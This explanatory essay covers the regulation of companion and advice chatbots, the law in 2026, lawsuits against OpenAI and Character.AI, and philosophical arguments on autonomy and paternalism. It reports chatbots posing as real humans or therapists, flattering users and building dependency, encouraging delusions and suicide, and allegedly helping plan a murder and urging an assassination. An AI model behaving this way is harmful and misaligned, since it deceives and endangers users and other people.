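# Personal choice and the regulation of companion and advice chatbots

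## Companion and advice chatbots, their users and the laws aimed at them

Companion and advice chatbots are conversational AI systems that people use for company, romance, emotional support and guidance on personal decisions. Lawmakers have begun to restrict them, which has started a dispute about personal choice. Adults who want an AI partner or adviser will usually consider that a private matter, like their choice of friends. Legislators see a very large number of users, some of whom come to harm. The rules they write may change the product for all users, including adults who were content with it.

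### Two kinds of product

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that acts as a friend, partner or confidant over repeated conversations, whether its maker designed it for that or its user came to use it that way. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples designed for this purpose. Character.AI's users talk to "characters", which include celebrity and fictional personas and some that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company, which is in bankruptcy, holds a large store of private conversations about users' mental health and relationships. In October 2026, a coalition of 40 attorneys general asked for protections for children and consumers in any sale of the business.

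An advice chatbot is a conversational AI system that people consult about health, relationships, work or other personal decisions. It is usually a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, which they may also use to write code or plan a holiday.

The two categories overlap a good deal. Someone who asks an assistant about a divorce in March and still talks to it most evenings in June has moved from seeking advice to seeking company without changing products. Assistants have also become more companionable. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran 100 test prompts through 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and scored the replies for "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest in the user. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a scale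 of 1 to 10. Another AI model did the scoring, so the scores are rough, but the upward trend was statistically clear.

Legal definitions reflect the overlap. California defines a companion chatbot partly as a system "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that this definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its maker intended, so the statute probably covers some general-purpose assistants too. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have broader definitions that cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. The dispute began with AI girlfriends and boyfriends, but these laws also affect people who use chatbots for other purposes.

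Legal scholars disagree about what kind of thing a companion is. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* sets out several positions. Clare Huntington of Columbia Law School notes that users experience companions as relationships, and draws on family law, which already intervenes in intimate life over abuse, neglect and imbalances of power. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem would have judges apply product liability, so that a harmed user could sue over a defective design or a missing warning. Carolyn Wheeler, writing in the *Texas A&M Law Review*, wants the US Food and Drug Administration to regulate therapy chatbots as medical devices. A medical-device regime can set standards of safety and effectiveness in advance, while a liability suit follows an injury.

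### How many adults use them

The best figures for adults come from Kirk and colleagues, who surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 people in the United Kingdom before an experiment on the effects of AI companionship. A third said they had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous twelve months, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Of those who had used AI in this way, 68% had turned to general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and only 5% to AI designed for companionship.

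The United Kingdom has roughly 54 million adults, so 8% would be more than four million people. That estimate may be too high, because everyone in the sample had signed up for a study that involved talking to an AI, and such people may be more willing than most to talk to one at home. The survey question was also broad, so the 33% includes people who had a single conversation after a bad day as well as those who had a year-long romance. However, the question left out practical advice about health, money or work, so the number of adults who use advice chatbots must be larger.

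Use was more common among the young, but the odds fell by only about 2% with each additional year of age, so the odds for a 60-year-old were a little over half those for a 30-year-old. Heavy users of AI in general were about eleven times as likely as others to have sought company or support from it. This is consistent with companionship growing out of ordinary use of an assistant, but a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first.

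Kirk and colleagues note that services such as Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI have together gained hundreds of millions of users, but that total covers all ages and gives little indication of how many adults use them regularly. The Regulatory Review reports that nearly three in four American teenagers have used an AI companion and that half use one regularly. The teenage figures help explain why so much of the legislation concerns minors.

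### Autonomy, harm and paternalism

The terms of this dispute come from philosophy. *Autonomy* is a person's capacity to direct their own life by their own judgement, and also their claim to have others respect that capacity. A widower exercises his autonomy when he chooses to spend the evening talking to a companion chatbot instead of watching television, knowing that it is software.

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic account of how far that claim extends. Under his *harm principle*, society may use power over a competent adult against their will only to prevent harm to others. The state could stop a chatbot from coaching its user to attack a neighbour, but it could not take the chatbot away merely because the user would be better off with human friends. The principle protects above all the *self-regarding choice*, which directly affects only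 the chooser, or affects others only with their free consent. Mill did not extend the principle to children, so it provides no objection to a law that restricts chatbots for 14-year-olds unless the law also changes what adults can have.

*Paternalism* means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. *Soft paternalism* interferes only when the choice is not sufficiently voluntary or informed. A notice telling users that they are talking to a machine is soft paternalism, because a user who believes they are talking to a human has not chosen to talk to a machine. *Hard paternalism* overrides a choice that is voluntary and informed. A ban on romantic chatbots for adults who understand what the chatbots are would be hard paternalism if its purpose were to protect those adults from their own choices.

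The same rule can be soft paternalism towards one user and hard paternalism towards another. A compulsory reminder to take a break helps someone who has lost track of the time, but is a small imposition on someone who meant to spend the whole evening talking to the chatbot. Most chatbot law is *population-level regulation*, meaning that it changes what is on offer to all users, or to a large class of them, whether or not a given user is at risk. If a state ordered every provider to switch off memory between conversations, for example, the order would affect isolated and sociable users alike. The legislature has no easy way of telling for which users a rule is soft paternalism and for which it is hard.

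### The state of the law in late 2026

American states have produced most of the legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year. The main measures apply to different parties.

| Measure | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot laws in twelve US states | Three states' laws in force by September 2026, nine more due in 2027 | Products for all users; extra duties for minors in ten of the states |
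| California SB 243 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Products for all users, with some duties for known minors |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Signed September 10, 2026; most duties start July 1, 2027 | Products for minors; adults indirectly, through age checks |
| New York S9051B | Signed October 28, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Products for minors |
| Federal GUARD Act | Proposed; current stage uncertain | Products for minors; adults indirectly, through age checks |
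| Eight state suits against OpenAI | Filed October 14, 2026 | One company's product for all users, with the stress on children |
| EU AI Act | In force, in stages | Products for all users |
| China's draft measures on human-like AI | Published December 2025 | Products for all users, with extra duties for minors and older people |

**Duties owed to every user.** *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve state laws as they stood on September 1. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, while those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. For adults as well as children, all twelve require providers to disclose that the user is communicating with an AI system and to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts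 or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require an escalation procedure for users with repeated or severe signs of crisis.

Several of the laws also forbid providers to let a chatbot pose as a mental health professional. At least eight other state laws impose the same ban on chatbots that offer mental health support, and Colorado's also covers posing as a dietitian or an attorney. These rules mainly affect advice chatbots. They limit what a product may claim to be, but adults can still ask it about a rash or a lease.

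None of this does much to restrict an adult who knows what the product is. Washington's law restricts such adults most, because it requires providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly presenting itself as human to any user. Some adults might enjoy that pretence even though they know the chatbot isn't human, and the rule's text makes no exception for them.

All the states in the comparison except New York and Rhode Island added heavier duties where the user is a minor. Providers must typically take reasonable measures to block sexually explicit content, avoid rewards that keep a child engaged, and prevent emotional manipulation and dependency. Parental controls are also common. Connecticut is stricter and forbids providers from offering a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

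New York has since filled its gap. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reported that the new law lists a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" and prohibits them when the user is under 18. They include suggestions that the chatbot is a real person with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child. The law also prohibits flattery, sexually explicit material, and messages that encourage secrecy or unhealthy behaviour. The state attorney general can sue over violations, and penalties could include damages, the destruction of data and the shutdown of the chatbot. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several of the categories are broad or undefined, leaving it uncertain "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". This uncertainty could also affect adults, because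 a company that cannot tell where the line is, or which of its users are children, might find it simplest to make one cautious product for everybody.

**Age checks.** California's two statutes show how a rule for children comes to affect adults. The first, SB 243, required disclosure and a suicide protocol for all users. If an operator knew a user was a minor, it also had to provide a break reminder every three hours and take measures against sexual content. An operator that did not know a user's age had no further duty. Under SB 1119, Eichen and Leong explain, an operator must now either determine each user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone.

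In practice an operator has three options. It can check ages and exclude minors, which leaves it with little else to do beyond publishing how it checks. It can check ages and run separate versions for adults and children. Or it can skip the checks and give everyone the children's version, which has persistent memory and push notifications switched off by default. Adults lose some privacy under the first two options and lose features under the third. Memory is the feature a companion most needs, since a chatbot that forgets each conversation can hardly sustain a relationship.

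How much privacy adults lose depends on how their age is checked. In an app, the operator will mostly rely on a signal from the phone's operating system that gives the user's age bracket, which is fairly unintrusive. A web browser may not provide that signal. In that case, regulations proposed by California's attorney general would let operators estimate age from a facial scan, inspect government identification, or use cryptographic methods that confirm adulthood and reveal nothing else, but would not let them rely on users ticking a box. Colorado's law also requires providers to estimate users' ages, and Georgia's requires it where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies it.

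The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go further than California does. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors and require providers to verify the age of every account holder. Its current stage is uncertain, but nothing suggests that it has become law, and Levy wrote on October 28, 2026, that Congress was doing little to regulate AI.

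Other federal bills also focus on children. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, which responds partly to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support. Senators Kim and Husted introduced a bill in July that would prohibit romantic interactions between chatbots and children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). In August, a Senate committee advanced four online-safety proposals, some of which cover chatbots. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, they would probably clash with a package that the House had already passed and that several senators considered too weak.

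**The suits against OpenAI.** Eight attorneys general have sued OpenAI to try to change ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a separate suit on October 14, 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the complaints share counsel and long identical passages. The states mainly charge that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. Much of their argument concerns what the company told parents, but they also contend that it falsely presented ChatGPT to the general public as trustworthy and reliable. Their examples include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and help with suicide. They cite ChatGPT's imitation of human emotion and its sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy, as evidence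 that OpenAI set out to build dependency.

These are allegations. According to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections in August, and the incidents in the complaints may all predate it. The company replied that it had built safeguards for children and would keep improving them. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous.

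The states' suits rely mainly on consumer protection law, and so on claims of deception. Someone who defends an adult's right to choose a chatbot can accept that basis, because a person misled by the seller has not made an informed choice. The remedy could be harder to accept. A court might order OpenAI only to correct its claims, or it might order the company to make its chatbot less agreeable for every adult user.

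Other states have also acted against OpenAI. Florida sued in June, and its Attorney General presented the case as the first of its kind in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Oregon followed on November 17 with a $2.035 billion action over child safety, described in the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). California also sued in November, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental agents, not companionship.

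The European Union has no statute specifically for companion chatbots, but its AI Act applies to them. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The Act also prohibits systems that distort people's behaviour by manipulating them, or by exploiting a vulnerability such as age or disability, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Both rules cover adults. How much flattery or simulated affection would count as manipulation is unsettled.

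China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, addressed adults' attachment more directly in its December 2025 draft measures on human-like AI. Providers would have to assess how dependent a user had become and step in if the signs were serious. They would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous conversation, and have a human take over if a user spoke explicitly of suicide.

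## The personal choice argument, premise by premise

People who want governments to leave adults alone with their chatbots often put their case in a phrase, such as "treat adults as adults". Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Competent adults have authority over their self-regarding choices.
2. Using a companion or advice chatbot is a self-regarding choice.
3. Adults who use these chatbots do so voluntarily and with enough information.
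4. If each of many choices is permissible, their sum gives the state no new ground for coercion.
5. Whoever would restrict a choice bears the burden of proof.

The conclusion is that adults should have unrestricted access to companion and advice chatbots. "Unrestricted" means free of limits that the state imposes for users' own good. The harm principle still allows the state to impose limits that protect other people.

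Premises 1 to 3 concern one adult and one chatbot. Premise 4 extends the result to millions of users, in answer to legislators who accept that each person may choose but worry about the total number of injuries. Premise 5 settles cases where the evidence is unclear. A premise can fail for some users and hold for the rest. If one user in fifty could not stop using a chatbot, the state would have a reason to protect that person, but the other forty-nine would still have a claim to be left alone.

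Later sections test premises 2 to 5. Premise 1 comes first because the rest depend on it. If adults had no special authority over their self-regarding, voluntary choices, it would hardly matter whether chatbot use was self-regarding or voluntary.

### Four grounds for an adult's authority

Philosophers have defended premise 1 on several grounds, and different evidence would defeat each of them.

**Individuality.** In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that people differ so much that a way of life that suits one person may stunt another. Nobody can find out which ways of life are good, or for whom, unless some people try unusual ones, which Mill called experiments in living. He also thought that people develop their judgement, like a muscle, by using it. *A Broader Liberty* (Gostin and Gostin, 2009) explains that Mill therefore saw value in letting people decide for themselves even when they choose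 something unhealthy.

An adult who takes an AI partner is trying something with almost no precedent, so the case fits Mill's description well. However, this ground would weaken if companions wore down the judgement that Mill wanted people to exercise, for instance by agreeing with users until they stopped questioning their own opinions. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their liberty to give it up. Evidence that a chatbot made its users less able to think or to leave would therefore count heavily against it, and much more than evidence that it made them somewhat less happy.

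**Personal sovereignty.** The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), compared a competent adult to a sovereign state. A country keeps authority over its territory even if it governs badly and a neighbour would do better. Feinberg argued that adults likewise have authority over their own bodies, privacy and plans, whether or not they use it wisely. No finding about users' well-being could defeat this argument. A critic would have to show that the choice was not really the user's own, or that it fell outside the user's domain because it wronged somebody else.

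The word "competent" therefore matters. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026) describes the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef who had had cognitive problems since a stroke. In March 2025 he left his home in New Jersey to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly assured him it was a real woman and had given him an address. He fell on the way and died three days later. Feinberg's principle gives no reason against intervening in such a case, since Wongbandue's capacity was in doubt and he mistakenly believed the chatbot was a real woman.

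**Knowledge of one's own good.** Mill also argued that adults care more about their own welfare than anyone else does, and know their own feelings and circumstances better. Officials have to work from general assumptions, which may be false or may not fit a particular person. These are factual claims, so evidence can undermine them. If most people who took up a companion to relieve loneliness ended up lonelier, their own expectations would be a poor guide. But a critic would also need to show that officials would make fewer mistakes. People are usually good judges of whether a conversation has comforted them, but much worse judges of whether two medicines are safe to take together.

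**State neutrality.** Liberal philosophers such as John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin held that the state should not justify its laws by claiming that one view of the good life is better than another. On this view, a legislature may not discourage AI partners on the ground that real love requires two minds. *Liberalism and Public Health Ethics* notes that some people become liberals because they see no prospect of settling moral disagreements and consider liberalism the most defensible way to live with them.

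Neutrality excludes certain reasons for a law but leaves the legislature free to pass the same law for other reasons. A state could not restrict romantic chatbots because they are undignified, but it could restrict them to prevent suicides, a goal shared by people with very different ideas of a good life. Neutrality also reaches some laws that the other grounds barely cover. *Sex Robots Are Here… and It's OK* (Brown, 2025) describes an Ohio bill that would bar AI systems from having the legal status of a spouse or domestic partner. The bill would not stop anyone from having an AI partner, so it barely affects personal sovereignty, but it would violate neutrality if legislators passed it to declare such relationships inferior. They might defend it with a neutral reason, such as the difficulty of giving legal duties to software.

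Advocates sometimes move between these grounds. Someone who defends companion chatbots because users say they feel better is making a factual claim and should be prepared to give it up if better studies find otherwise. An argument from sovereignty does not depend on those studies, but it gives readers who care mainly about how people's lives turn out little reason to agree.

### The case for hard paternalism

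Sarah Conly, an American philosopher, attacked the claim about knowledge in *Against Autonomy* (2012). She used psychological research to argue that people predictably overvalue immediate pleasures and underestimate their own risks, and that information does little to correct them. Most of these errors are about how to achieve their goals. Smokers generally want long and healthy lives, and smoking makes that less likely. Banning cigarettes therefore helps them achieve what they already want, even though it overrides their decision to smoke.

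Conly would allow such coercion only if the activity really conflicts with the person's own long-term goals, the measure works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and no more efficient measure is available. Smoking easily meets the first condition because hardly anyone wants lung cancer. The condition is much harder to meet for companion chatbots because users have different goals. Some hope to marry and have children, while others want a pleasant evening and no obligations. The same chatbot could frustrate the first group's goals and serve the second group's well.

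Gostin and Gostin thought that paternalists should stop arguing about what individuals really want and instead judge a policy by its effects on the whole population. A liberal has a good answer to any argument from weak willpower, because adults know they are fallible and can still take responsibility for their decisions. More than 4,000 Americans died on motorcycles in 2004, over 85% more than in 1997, and Gostin and Gostin blamed the increase mainly on states that had repealed or relaxed their helmet laws. They argued that when a policy greatly benefits the population and burdens each individual only slightly, as a helmet law does, calling it paternalistic should not be enough to defeat it.

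They called the result a "broader freedom", since people who are healthy and alive have more choices. They drew on the philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom autonomy requires an adequate range of options, not every option. On that view, an adult who cannot buy one kind of companion may be just as autonomous as before if enough other ways of finding company remain.

Paternalists often point out that nearly everyone accepts seat belt laws and restrictions on smoking, so a theory that condemned them would probably be wrong. *Liberalism and Public Health Ethics* replies that liberal principles permit much more than their critics suppose. Bans on smoking in enclosed spaces protect other people, and intervention in food markets can fulfil duties of social justice to people who cannot afford decent food. Liberal principles also allow soft paternalism towards people whose choices are substantially involuntary.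 Gostin and Gostin had anticipated this kind of answer and found it evasive, at least for helmet laws, because the main purpose of those laws is to protect the wearer, even when judges cite the cost of ambulances.

A second reply concerns the measurement of benefits. Gostin and Gostin conceded that science cannot determine whether health matters more than some other good. This matters little for helmet laws, because the rider gives up some comfort and may avoid a fatal head injury. But a ban on companion chatbots could take away what a user regards as the most important relationship in their life, so it would fail Gostin and Gostin's low-burden test unless the evidence of harm were very strong. A notice that the user is talking to software would easily pass.

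The population argument gives a good reason to reject the absolute version of premise 1, under which no collective benefit could justify even a small imposition on a competent adult. It is much weaker support for severe restrictions. Committed believers in sovereignty will not accept even the small imposition, and Gostin and Gostin admitted that they might never persuade people who think certain norms allow no exceptions.

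*Liberalism and Public Health Ethics* also concedes that liberals can probably accept hard paternalism as a side effect, if a blanket rule is necessary to protect people who need soft paternalism and its effect on everyone else is proportionate. Most chatbot laws are blanket rules of this kind. A liberal could therefore keep premise 1 and still support limits on what all adults may have, if the state had shown that no narrower measure would protect vulnerable users.

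### How FIRE and ITIF make the argument

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free speech group, comes closest to making the full argument about chatbots. Its *The case for treating adults as adults when it comes to AI chatbots* responds to lawsuits by adults who blame long conversations with ChatGPT for their delusions and psychological distress. One case reportedly involved a man who came to believe the chatbot was conscious and who died by suicide. FIRE calls these cases tragic but argues that if the suits succeeded, developers would have to remove anything that might trigger their most vulnerable users, leaving capable adults with a chatbot fit for someone on suicide watch.

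FIRE holds that adulthood includes "the freedom to err", which is close to Feinberg's idea of sovereignty. It adds that a person always decides what to ask a chatbot and what to do with the reply. It accepts that AI influences adults but denies that they are helpless against it. This position is reasonable, but it leaves open how much influence would make a choice involuntary. FIRE's historical evidence is weaker. FIRE recalls the hundreds of complaints that followed Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, and observes that the predicted harm never came. Some warnings about popular products are false alarms, but others are correct, as the warnings about cigarettes were.

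FIRE also opposes age-check rules that affect adults. Coleman (2026), in *Senate's Rush to Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody*, criticised a package backed by Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, that would in effect make all users identify themselves. FIRE also objected to New York bill S 5668, which would require every user to verify their age and would fine providers when a "misleading" or "harmful" reply led to demonstrable harm. Such a law could penalise a provider for advice that a competent adult had asked for and freely followed.

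The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, writes mainly about minors. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* argues that a ban would deprive young people of tutoring, practice in social skills and support at any hour. Premise 1 covers only competent adults, so it cannot support that argument. ITIF's case extends to adults because age checks would put their privacy at risk and some bills use very broad definitions. ITIF reads the CHAT Act, a federal bill that would require a parent to register a child's account, as covering ChatGPT and even Siri.

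ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* says more about adults. Companions can help lonely people when no friend or relative is available, and users can try out sides of themselves they would not show in public. ITIF fears that providers would respond to vague duties, such as the "duty of loyalty" in a North Carolina bill, by making companions harder for everyone to use. It accepts that overly agreeable companions could encourage unhealthy attachments, but considers disclosure, limits on reward systems and professional involvement in mental health chatbots more reasonable than bans. Because ITIF is weighing the benefits and drawbacks of particular laws, new evidence could change its conclusions. Evidence of harm would have less effect on FIRE's position, which rests on a right.

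### The user as a listener

In the United States, the argument also has a constitutional version. The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, and courts have long held that it protects listeners as well as speakers. *AI & the First Amendment* (Coleman, 2026), a presentation to Kentucky legislators, lists the people who prompt chatbots among those with rights, alongside developers and the businesses that deploy AI. The argument does not depend on the chatbot itself having rights. On this view, a state that forbids a companion chatbot to express affection is preventing an adult from hearing something the adult wants to hear.

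This version has more practical force than the moral argument because a court can strike down a statute. It also depends on the further premise that a chatbot's output is speech. That premise came before a federal court in Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had formed an attachment to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, which she alleged had encouraged him. The defendants asked the court to dismiss her claims on First Amendment grounds. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* explains that they argued partly that a victory for Garcia would violate the right of Character.AI's users to interact with the service.

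In May 2025, the court ruled that the company could assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller who had challenged a law against selling to young men. This part of the ruling helps the personal choice argument because the court recognised that a limit on the seller can also be a limit on the buyer. Mill took the same view in *On Liberty*, objecting to bans on the sale of alcohol and opium because they infringed the buyer's liberty.

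However, the judge was not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared chatbots to social media and to video games, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), but in the judge's view they had not explained how the comparison worked. She relied on a concurring opinion in an earlier social media case, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person still makes an expressive choice when a company leaves its decisions to a language model. The judge also allowed product liability claims over the app's design, such as its lack of age checks and its characters' human mannerisms, but not over the ideas it expressed. Most of Garcia's claims could go ahead. The court had to assume at this point that her allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the chatbot had caused her son's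 death.

Free speech advocates criticised the ruling. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that a chatbot's output expresses the choices of the developers who trained it and the users who steer it. The law professor Eric Goldman thinks that words strung together are obviously speech, and that the harder question is who the speaker is. In his commentary, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he also rejects the distinction between design and expression, because a developer expresses itself partly through design. Yet he was very uncomfortable about celebrating a right to receive speech when the listener was allegedly addicted to it and had used it for self-harm. His unease concerns premise 3, since a right to listen protects choice only if the listener is choosing.

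Thayer (2026) takes the opposite side in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*. He argues that chatbots deserve much weaker protection than social media because they respond to individual users and do not serve as public squares. States may therefore, in his view, require accounts and age checks. This distinction is odd from the user's point of view, since a private conversation about grief or sex may matter more to an adult's autonomy than anything the same person posts in public.

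No higher court has resolved the dispute. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), the judge refused an immediate appeal in July 2025 because the case would have continued even if the companies had won the appeal. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reported that the court then dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found that courts had still given no definitive guidance.

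The issue has since arisen in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a woman's claim that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. A ruling there might decide whether chatbot output is speech, but it would have little bearing on self-regarding choices. Fortune (2026) mentions a suit over a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly goaded him to ignore his family. That suit could be a closer test because he was an adult and the main harm was to himself.

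### Three cases

Suppose a 70-year-old widow talks to a companion chatbot every night, understands that it is software and looks forward to the conversation. All four grounds support her. She knows better than any official whether the conversation comforts her, and the state has no business ranking it below a call to her sister. Conly would have a reason to intervene only if the widow wanted human company and the chatbot was keeping her from finding it. Gostin and Gostin could justify a disclosure notice, which would barely burden her.

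A stronger measure would be harder to defend. As FIRE describes it, New York's S 5668 would shut down certain companions for 24 hours after a user expresses potential self-harm. If the widow said one night that she wished she had died with her husband, she might lose her companion for the next day. Some users might turn to a relative or a crisis line, and others might simply be alone. A legislature would need evidence about which happens more often before claiming that the rule protects people like her.

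**A man who gives up dating for a companion.** He gives up more than the widow does, and the choice may be hard to reverse, since it could affect whether he ever has a family. Sovereignty and neutrality protect him as firmly as they protect her. Brown expects that only a small minority will prefer a chatbot to a human partner, because most people want their affection returned, and thinks that "we should just let them be". Brown is a journalist and made this prediction early in the history of these products. If millions of people did give up dating, the man's own claim would be unchanged, but legislators would have a larger social effect to consider under premise 4.

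He knows his own good less reliably than the widow knows hers. He can judge how the companion makes him feel now, but not how he will feel at 60 about relationships he never had. Mill's argument from individuality can be used on either side. The man is trying a new way of life, and others may learn from the result, but a partner that never disagrees with him gives him little practice in compromise. Under Conly's approach, the answer would depend on his goals. The companion is a poor means if he wants a wife and children, but it may be a good one if he has never enjoyed dating. A law covering all users would have to treat these two men alike. An optional feature that asked users about their goals and occasionally reminded them of their answers would suit both better than a ban on romantic chatbots.

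Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a lawsuit by a patient who allegedly followed a chatbot's advice over a doctor's. The patient, a Florida pastor, alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

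Neutrality is of little use here, because the patient and the doctor both want the patient to recover. The patient usually doesn't know best either. He can say how much pain or risk he will accept, but the doctor knows more about blood clots. Sovereignty still gives him the right to refuse treatment, as competent adults generally can, even when doctors think the refusal is foolish. But if he refused because a chatbot had told him something false, he was not choosing the risk he actually ran, and premise 3 may fail.

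A patient's authority over his own body does not give a company the right to sell him bad advice. The state already regulates what doctors and pharmacists may tell patients, and patients remain free to ignore the advice. It could also require a chatbot that answers medical questions to meet a standard of accuracy and to recommend urgent care when someone describes the symptoms of an embolism, while leaving the patient free to stay at home.

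## Whether chatbot use affects only the user

Premise 2 is that using a companion or advice chatbot is a self-regarding choice. Critics reply that users have partners, children, friends and neighbours, and that a private conversation can change how a user behaves towards them. If that change counts as harm to others, the harm principle no longer protects the choice, and legislators can restrict chatbots without defending paternalism.

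### Where Mill drew the line

In *On Liberty*, Mill imagined a critic who objects that "no person is an entirely isolated being". The critic argues that a man who ruins his health or finances harms the people who depend on him, may come to rely on charity, and sets a bad example. Mill agreed that people who harm themselves can seriously affect their families and, to a lesser degree, society, but he denied that this was enough to justify coercion.

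Almost every choice affects somebody else. A woman who stays up late with a novel may be short-tempered at breakfast, and if she takes a job abroad, her parents will see less of her. If any effect on others were enough to justify regulating a choice, adults would have almost no protected choices left, and the harm principle would permit the interference Mill wanted it to rule out.

Mill therefore considered what kind of effect an act has on others. The law may act when someone breaches "a distinct and assignable obligation" to another person, or causes definite damage, or a definite risk of damage, to an individual or the public. A father who drinks away the money his children need has breached a duty to them. The state may punish him for that breach but not for the drinking, and Mill thought he would be equally at fault if he had invested the money prudently. Likewise, Mill thought the law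 should not punish someone simply for being drunk, but should punish a policeman who is drunk on duty.

Some conduct hurts people without violating their rights. Mill thought that a man whose bad habits grieve his family deserves their reproach, and that his friends may avoid him, but that the law should not intervene. He was even more tolerant of what he called "constructive injury", the loss to society when someone is less useful than they might have been but has broken no specific duty and has not perceptibly hurt any identifiable person. He thought society could bear that loss for the sake of freedom.

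In Mill's terms, definite harm to others gives society jurisdiction over the conduct that causes it, but legislators must still ask whether interfering would do more good than harm, and what to interfere with. If a mother talks to a companion chatbot all day while her toddler goes hungry, she has breached a plain duty, but laws against child neglect already cover her and need not mention chatbots. To justify restricting the product, a legislature would have to show that the product itself puts other people at definite risk.

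### Violence against other people

Some plaintiffs say that chatbot use can also affect people other than the user. James Gates, a North Carolina man, has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him as their marriage broke down. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit alleges that the chatbot fed her delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him and getting away with it. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill*.

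Gates survived, but Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* counts his case as the tenth homicide that ChatGPT has allegedly abetted in less than two years. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports 30 new suits over the company's alleged role in a school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. All 30 concern one attack, so the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to how often such violence happens. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) mentions a man whose AI companion encouraged him to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II.

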